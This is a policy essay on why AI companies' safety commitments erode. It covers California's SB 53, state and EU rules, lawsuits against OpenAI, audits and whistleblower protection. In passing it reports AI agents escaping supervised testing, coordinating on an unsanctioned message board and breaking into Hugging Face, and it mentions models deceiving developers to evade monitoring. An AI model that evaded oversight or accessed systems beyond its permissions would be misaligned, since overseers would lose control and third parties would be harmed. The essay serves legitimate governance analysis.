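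Florida's suit against OpenAI shows why vague promises are hard to enforce. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". A judge could easily call this puffery, the legal term for boasts too general for a reasonable person to rely on. The state also cites more specific statements, in which OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. Four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, and the others include negligence and product liability, which do not require a broken promise.

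### Promises to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact, and omissions that make other statements misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss.

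Massey Energy, an American coal company, had told investors that safety came first and that its accident rate was better than the industry's. In April 2010 an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 miners, and its share price fell. Investors sued, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, and the company that had since bought Massey settled for $265 million. In 2019 an appeals court rejected investors' claim against Cigna, a health insurer that had said it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules, because it considered the statement too generic for investors to rely on. By that reasoning, an AI company that publishes the number of hours it spent testing a model would be more exposed to such a claim than one that says it takes testing seriously.

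Companies get some protection from lawsuits over their plans and forecasts, especially if they include meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. Buyers can also sue over a materially false statement in an offering's registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, a description of its safety practices in those documents would carry more legal risk than the same words in a blog post.

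Cautious wording rules out many of these claims. Anthropic says the goals in its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments", so an investor could hardly claim to have been deceived if the company missed one. Securities law also protects investors rather than the public, whom safety promises are meant to protect. If a company breaks a promise to pause and its shares rise, investors have lost nothing and the public has no claim.

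### California's SB 53

California addressed the problem directly in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects,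 including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the protection of model weights and risks from the company's own use of its models.

The law requires a company to "comply with" its published framework, so a company that ignores it now faces a civil penalty, rather than the embarrassment it would have faced before 2026. But the law requires the company only to describe how it "approaches" each subject. It does not set how dangerous a model may be, how long testers must spend on it, or when the company must stop.

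The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law thus requires two of the usual signs of honest revision, publicity and reasons. But a company can still replace a strong rule with a weak one just before a release and explain the change afterward. The law doesn't specify which version binds the company between the change and its publication.

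The company must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, summarizing its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, Google would have struggled to justify releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but free public access is hard to describe that way. The company still partly decides when an updated model counts as new, but it must explain in its framework how it determines whether a modification is substantial.

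Finally, a company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so on the plain text a company that sincerely misreads its framework and then breaks it has still failed to comply. A judge could for the first time decide what a company's framework means in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI denies any breach and calls its own wording ambiguous (Fortune, 2026).

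Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. The law is somewhat weaker than an earlier draft, which set the maximum at $10 million and would have made companies publish risk assessments of their internal models, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Companies now send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office instead. Annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, which would have begun in 2030, were also dropped, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly.

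### New York, Illinois and the European code

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless there is imminent danger to life. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated to have that ban removed.

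Illinois adopted the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit should make it harder for a company to quietly shorten its tests while claiming to follow its framework. But if auditors check only whether the company followed its framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy.

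The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have signed the voluntary code of practice. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets the amount, it takes into account any commitments the developer has made under the code.

Signatories to the code also promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its serious risks are acceptable, which the American laws do not require. Anthropic signed the code in 2025 and has not left it, so it still has something like a pause commitment in Europe after dropping the one in its own policy. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must state them in a framework that European officials can examine and challenge.

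### The incentive to write less

A company could write in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for at least three weeks, or that the company will conduct appropriate testing. Both statements satisfy California's duty to publish, but only the first can easily lead to a penalty. A company lawyer would recommend the second, even if the company intended to test for a month. Similarly, once regulators began to enforce privacy policies, many companies filled them with broad statements about what they "may" do.

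Anthropic used separate documents for its legal and voluntary commitments. On December 19, 2025, it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its new Frontier Compliance Framework would meet the legal requirements, and the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", including where it went beyond the law. Anthropic said SB 53 ensured that developers could not quietly abandon their transparency practices later.

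Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary document, so its statement about quiet abandonment was accurate. But because the two documents were separate, the most demanding promise was in the one the company did not regard as its legal framework. In a footnote to version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic widens the gap by declining to use any statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" and reserving the term for dangers such as existential threats.

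The separation may not hold up legally. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy qualifies. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a company says about catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. Anthropic could reply that it has clearly told readers which document is which.

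Anthropic's legally required compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the company's voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explanation. The compliance framework very probably kept these risks because the statute names them. A list of compulsory subjects can therefore prevent one kind of erosion, the removal of whole subjects, even if the company decides how much to promise about each.

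The other rewrites provide little evidence that legal liability made companies promise less. Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their conditional or weakened texts between February and May 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53 in September. Anthropic issued version 3.0 after the law took effect, but cited competition and distorted incentives as its reasons. It also promised detailed public risk reports, which go further than the confidential summaries California requires.

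Legal risk may still have contributed to companies weakening their commitments. A company worried about liability has no reason to say so, and a careful lawyer would have welcomed Anthropic's move from commitments to recommendations. The legal incentive to weaken promises is also new. Weak penalties and a lack of court rulings have so far given companies little reason to fear liability for what they publish, but the incentive should grow if a state wins a large case.

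### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

SB 53 does not always require a developer to tell the state when its AI agents attack another company, even if hundreds of agents take part. In the law's first serious test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack triggered no duty to report. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

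OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. On August 21 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections throughout development against models that evade a company's internal controls. No other major AI laboratory had yet asked for changes to the law.

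OpenAI's request addresses a real gap, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for less. But the request closely fits an incident that OpenAI had already made public. The proposed definition might not cover an agent that disabled a hospital's computers without reading any confidential files. A stronger law would also impose on competitors the duties that OpenAI was now under pressure to accept. That gives OpenAI a good reason to support regulation, but its support should not be mistaken for a sacrifice.

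### California sues

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 and the following sections of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibit unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs a whole community.

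SB 53 does not appear in the caption, but the state could still rely on it indirectly, because a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice under section 17200. SB 53 also expressly adds its duties to those under other laws, so a company can't use compliance with it as a defense to claims under the older ones.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant supervision, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and obstructed the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

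These are mostly claims about what OpenAI was doing at the time, and deception law applies most easily to statements of that kind. Under section 17200, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI intended it. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large because judges have some freedom in counting violations and a misleading statement can reach many people.

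The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. California could win by showing that the testing endangered the public, and a judge might then say little about OpenAI's assurances. Such a win would encourage companies to test more safely without making their published commitments more reliable. A ruling on the assurances would matter more for voluntary commitments, but it could also lead other companies to say less about how they test.

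### Anthropic's bill and its critics

Federal law could replace all these state rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, reached the same level of harm as in SB 53, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

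The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly backing away from their safety commitments. Its positions on the two measures are compatible if the federal replacement is at least as strong, but critics thought it was weaker.

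They compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and would make it much harder to block a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Encode's Nathan Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

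The objection about blocking seems the strongest. Evidence about a model's dangers is usually ambiguous, as Anthropic has often said, so a department that had to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent would rarely be ready before the release. Anthropic could answer that an official with wider powers might use them to punish a company for other reasons, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. But judicial review would protect against such abuse even if the threshold were lower.

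In his November essay, Amodei outlined tougher legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary version of that wait is 14 days, so without a law, even a company that proposes a rule may follow only part of it, and its rivals can ignore it. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. That is possible, since a large company can withstand delays and audits that would put a small one out of business, but a rule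 that applied only to the few most advanced developers would mainly slow Anthropic and its closest rivals.

### Statutes can slip too

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The first of these duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the deadline for the first group of systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It delayed the deadline for the second group, AI built into products such as machinery, by a year, to August 2, 2028.

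The timing of the delay resembles a company rewriting its framework just before a release. European officials had a reasonable justification, because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. But the delay still left job applicants and borrowers without the promised protection, and it rewarded companies that had put off preparing.

Unlike a company, the Commission had to propose the change in public and get the European Parliament and the member states' governments to agree, which took about eight months. Opponents could see the new text before it took effect and try to change it. In return, they also got a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people, which the same amendment imposed from December 2, 2026. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework without anyone's agreement and has 30 days to explain the change.

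## Drafting, outside interpreters and protected objectors

A company can give up some of its freedom to rewrite its own promises without waiting for a law. It can draft them more precisely, let an outsider decide what they mean, and protect employees who notice when practice departs from the text. Each measure guards against a particular kind of erosion and has its own drawback, and companies have so far adopted few of them.

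### A harder promise to stretch

A company can weaken a promise to "test every model before release" by reinterpreting almost any word in it. A tighter version might require that outside testers have the final version of a model for at least fifteen working days before anyone else outside the company can use it, even as a preview. It might also treat an updated system as a new model if the system scores more than five points higher on a named set of tests than the last version those testers examined.

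The words "the last version those testers examined" keep small updates from adding up to a large unexamined improvement. Suppose a company issues ten updates, each four points better than the one before. If it compares each update with its predecessor, none exceeds the five-point limit, and the model improves by forty points without an outside examination. If it compares each update with the last version examined, the second is eight points ahead, so every second update goes to the testers.

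A precise commitment can also set the wrong requirement. Fifteen days may be far too short for a strange new model and a waste of time for a harmless one, and a company could greatly improve a model's dangerous skill that the named tests don't cover. Anthropic's original three-month interval between evaluations was precise, but by the company's own account it led to rushed tests.

Anthropic's safety roadmap, a list of goals that accompanies its policy, shows a milder form of the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of the goals, which were to launch some ambitious research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals are easy to check, but meeting them doesn't make a model safer unless the research succeeds or the company acts on the report. Anthropic then replaced the first goal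 with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which is the right way to fix a target that measured only activity.

A number therefore works best as a minimum, paired with a statement of its purpose. The company would promise at least fifteen days of testing, and enough testing to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Meeting the minimum would not excuse a failure to find out. The second half of the promise is vague, and somebody will eventually interpret it to allow less testing, but the minimum would still require fifteen days.

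### Showing what changed, and waiting

Publishing a comparison of the old and new text makes it harder to amend a policy quietly. Anthropic's policy page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for version 2.1, which dropped the promise to define each level's tests early, or for version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length elsewhere, and because that version was a complete rewrite, a marked-up copy would be mostly crossed-out text. For a change that large, readers need a list of situations that shows what each version requires the company to do. A company that writes this list itself will be tempted to pick situations in which the new text looks good.

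If a company reinterprets a commitment without changing its wording, comparing versions of the text won't reveal the change. The company could make these changes visible by keeping a public log of its interpretations, with an entry each time staff decide that a model, a release or a threshold falls outside a rule. Much of the log would be dull, but OpenAI's narrower reading of its misalignment safeguards would have appeared there under its own heading instead of deep in a safety report.

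A waiting period would keep a company from weakening its policy just before a release. The company could make the policy stricter at once, but a weaker rule would take effect only after, say, 60 days. Recent versions of Anthropic's policy took effect on the day the company announced them. Under a 60-day rule, OpenAI would have had to publish its interpretation of its policy in early December 2025 to use it for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

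Waiting does harm when the old rule is wrong. If a required safeguard turns out to create a security hole, nobody should have to keep it for two months. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but the company could then widen the exception. The company would also have to decide which changes count as weakening, and a single revision can weaken one rule and strengthen another. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, dropped the promise about early tests but added two more advanced thresholds. It would be safer to delay every change unless an outside reviewer agrees that it makes the policy stricter. The delay must also apply to changes to the delay rule itself, or the company could repeal that rule and then weaken the policy without waiting.

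### What contract lawyers learned about silence

In contract law, a party can waive, or give up, a right by words or by conduct. A landlord who accepts the rent a week late every month for two years may lose the right to evict the tenant for paying late. Commercial contracts therefore often contain a non-waiver clause, under which a party that tolerates one breach keeps the right to act on the next.

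Courts have often held that the parties can waive this clause too. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, wrote in 1919 that a clause forbidding changes "may be changed like any other". In a 2009 English case, a phone-card company called Tele2 had failed to give the Post Office some guarantees that their contract required. The Post Office carried on with the contract for almost a year before trying to end it over that failure. The Court of Appeal held that the Post Office could no longer do so, because it had chosen to keep the contract in force by carrying on, and the non-waiver clause did not undo that choice.

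The Supreme Court of Texas gave such a clause more force in 2017. A landlord had repeatedly accepted late rent under a lease that said doing so would not waive any rights. The court held that accepting late rent could not be enough to waive the clause itself. Together, these cases suggest that the clause protects well when a party has overlooked a few breaches, but unreliably after a long course of conduct. Even then, a party who has tolerated lateness can usually restore the deadline by giving reasonable notice that she will insist on it from now on.

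A non-waiver clause suits joint pledges better than a company's own framework, which has no second party who could waive anything. The signatories of the Seoul commitments could have agreed that nobody's silence about a missed date or a loose reading would alter the text. Britain and South Korea could then have published a short notice in February 2025 naming the companies that were late and confirming that later deadlines stood. Under the rules on acquiescence, a state's failure to react counts against it, and the notice would have served as a reaction. The clause is easy to write, but governments that have one may feel excused from complaining, and companies will then still learn from their silence that lapses are tolerated.

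### Why the author should not be the interpreter

People who draft a rule remember what they meant by it, and can sincerely read that meaning into words that don't express it. OpenAI said it had always intended its misalignment safeguards to depend on long-range autonomy. That may be true, but the public had only the text. An interpreter who took no part in the drafting also has only the text, and has less to lose from a strict answer. She can also abandon a bad reading without admitting a mistake of her own, which helped Jack Goldsmith withdraw the interrogation memo.

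Outside interpreters are slower, though, and need technical skill and access to confidential information to do the job well. If the company pays them and can replace them, they may also learn to interpret the rules the way it wants.

Anthropic has moved a little way in this direction. Version 3.2 of its policy, in force since April 29, 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic still selects the reviewers, but the trustees must approve its choice, and the company must brief them regularly. The Responsible Scaling Officer still decides what the policy means, so if a reviewer thought the officer had misread a threshold, the trustees could object but not overrule the officer. Their strongest power comes from outside the policy. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that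 the trust elects a majority of the board and that trustees may not directly hold company stock. However, replacing directors would be a drastic way to settle a dispute over a definition.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can reject their advice. The chief executive, or someone he designates, has the final say on safeguards, though the board can reverse that decision. Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* reported that in 2024 OpenAI made its safety committee independent, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, with the power to stop a release over safety concerns. On paper, that power is more direct than what Anthropic's trustees got in version 3.2. But the committee can act only on questions that reach it. If the Safety Advisory Group decides that a requirement does not apply to a model, there may be no disputed safeguard for the committee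 to review.

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such decisions as staff make them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with some evaluators. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives an idea of what outsiders can learn from internal records that they could not learn from a published safety framework. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

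But access doesn't give examiners authority, and those who share an office with the people they examine tend to become sympathetic to them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long placed examiners inside big banks. One of them, Carmen Segarra, examined Goldman Sachs from late 2011 and concluded that it lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, citing her performance, and a court later dismissed her lawsuit. Whoever was right about her case, a review the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 had already found its staff too deferential to the banks.

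Those examiners had government backing, but a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. A fixed term would make that harder, as would a right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval, after removing secrets that could help an attacker. Companies will resist the right to publish because they and the evaluators will disagree about which secrets could help an attacker.

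### The people who see it first

Employees are best placed to see a commitment eroding, because they know how long the last test took and what the manager said when it overran. They also have the most to lose by saying so. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. Executives had called for faster testing, according to emails the newspaper saw.

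Internal channels are the easiest protection to provide for such staff. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its employees a revised policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and on retaliation, and it published the policy in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is a good idea because erosion seldom looks like a violation at first, and an employee who is unsure whether a shortened test still counts as a test will ask about it long before accusing anyone. Still, internal reports go to the company, and if it has decided to accept a looser practice, it can acknowledge the report and continue the practice.

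California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the gravest safety risks if they report, with reasonable cause, either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. The law requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so the protection also covers reports that they have breached those frameworks. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

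However, the law protects only reports made to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act on them. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. It also would not clearly protect someone who reported a breach of a purely voluntary policy, such as the one Anthropic keeps separate from its legal framework.

The first of these gaps mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company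 of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose work involves an outside evaluator might well send it something that a confidentiality policy forbids, and nobody can judge how serious that was without knowing what the three researchers shared and which rule it broke. AI companies have secrets that would endanger other people if leaked, such as unrepaired flaws in their defences. Whoever is right, colleagues have seen three safety researchers lose their jobs in a dispute that, according to one of them, concerned an outside evaluator. A prudent colleague will now write to METR less often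 and less frankly.

A company could remove much of this fear by listing which outsiders staff may speak to without permission, and the few things they may never send, such as model weights. The list might include trustees, embedded evaluators and METR. Some employees would misuse it to pursue quarrels, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. But an employee who followed the list would know beforehand that the conversation was allowed, and the company could still dismiss someone who did not follow it.

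### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page document that is a suitable test case for all these protections. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the "super intelligence" in its title just means AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI.

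Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways;
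2. an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they operate as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

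The design has some merit. An auditor who reports to a committee of directors can bypass the managers who want to release the model, and the White House commitments of 2023 had no auditor. The first layer also responds to real events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems they should not have. Anthropic had reported four such incidents.

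The accord is weakly drafted, though. The controls must be "robust", but the four layers contain no number, capability threshold or date, so a company that hires its first auditor in 2028 could say it had complied. Reporters disagreed about how firm the promise was. Webindia123 wrote that the document "mandates" the four layers, whereas *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) described them as recommendations. "Mandates" seems more accurate, because the signatories end by saying that their companies "are committed to doing this".

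Trump posted the accord on his social media site, so outsiders can compare its text with later versions. They have no such text for the government's separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked Trump three weeks earlier to publish. But the accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly and write updated standards, and the four layers don't require them to publish those standards or to wait before a weaker one takes effect. The commitments that matter in practice could end up in documents that nobody outside the meetings has read.

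Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 commitments, which included promises to protect model weights and report publicly on what models can do. The four layers contain neither promise. If officials come to treat the accord as the successor to the 2023 text, both could disappear as the Seoul risk thresholds did.

The four layers include nothing about silence, and the companies have little reason to criticise one another. A company that has just disclosed a rogue model of its own is unlikely to object to a rival's. Someone in government might object instead. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump said he would name a person to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". An overseer with the authority to decide what "robust"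 means would fill the largest gap in the accord. But the four layers don't create one, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" while praising the companies for policing themselves.

The undertaking doesn't protect staff either. The second layer depends on an internal team willing to tell managers that their controls don't work, but the undertaking gives the team's members no anonymous channel and no protection against dismissal. OpenAI announced that it had dismissed its three researchers ten days after Brockman signed.

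At some of these companies, even the board committee is less independent than it sounds. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so a director who angers him by holding back a model can expect to lose their seat.

### Where the accord is likely to erode first

The companies will probably break the promise about hacking first, because none of them can currently "ensure" that models never gain access to systems in unintended ways. But each breach is an identifiable event, and several companies have been disclosing such breaches. The promise would be eroding if a company began describing break-ins as intended because they happened during security tests, or if the number of disclosures fell while outsiders kept finding incidents.

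The outside audit is likely to erode sooner and less visibly. It is the only undertaking that requires a company to admit outsiders. Deutscher observes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so parts of the other layers may require little more than relabeling existing work. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. The accord also allows an "auditor or evaluator", and a company could use the word "evaluator" to count a contractor's tests of a single model as its independent assessment.

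The phrase "as intended" gives a company even more latitude, because the auditor has to check whether the controls work as the company means them to. The company can therefore weaken its safeguards substantially and still pass every year. For example, it could pass one audit by reviewing its agents' activity weekly, as it intended, then decide that monthly reviews are enough and pass the next audit by doing those.

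Researchers had described better audits before anyone signed the accord. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party verification, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", that tests companies against relevant standards as well as their own claims. It proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even against deception. By its account, even the best current outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are normal in older industries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that auditing a model gives the most direct view of its dangerous abilities, but that auditing the surrounding systems and management covers more and stays useful for longer, because so much now depends on whether the organisation's controls work. A signatory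 that took the third layer seriously could state which assurance level its audit would reach and promise not to go lower.

Without such a statement, the first round of audits will have to serve as the baseline. Later audits can be compared with it on how many days the auditors spent, whether they saw unreleased models and internal logs, which controls they examined and what standard they used. If the auditors had six weeks and full access in the first year, and one week with a set of documents in the third, the promise has eroded even though every company still has an independent auditor. A change of auditor soon after a critical report would be a bad sign, particularly if the new one asks for less. Companies could also let auditors plant a fault, such as a test agent that tries to leave its sandbox, and publish how long the controls took to catch it. That result would be hard to explain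 away because it does not depend on what anyone intended.
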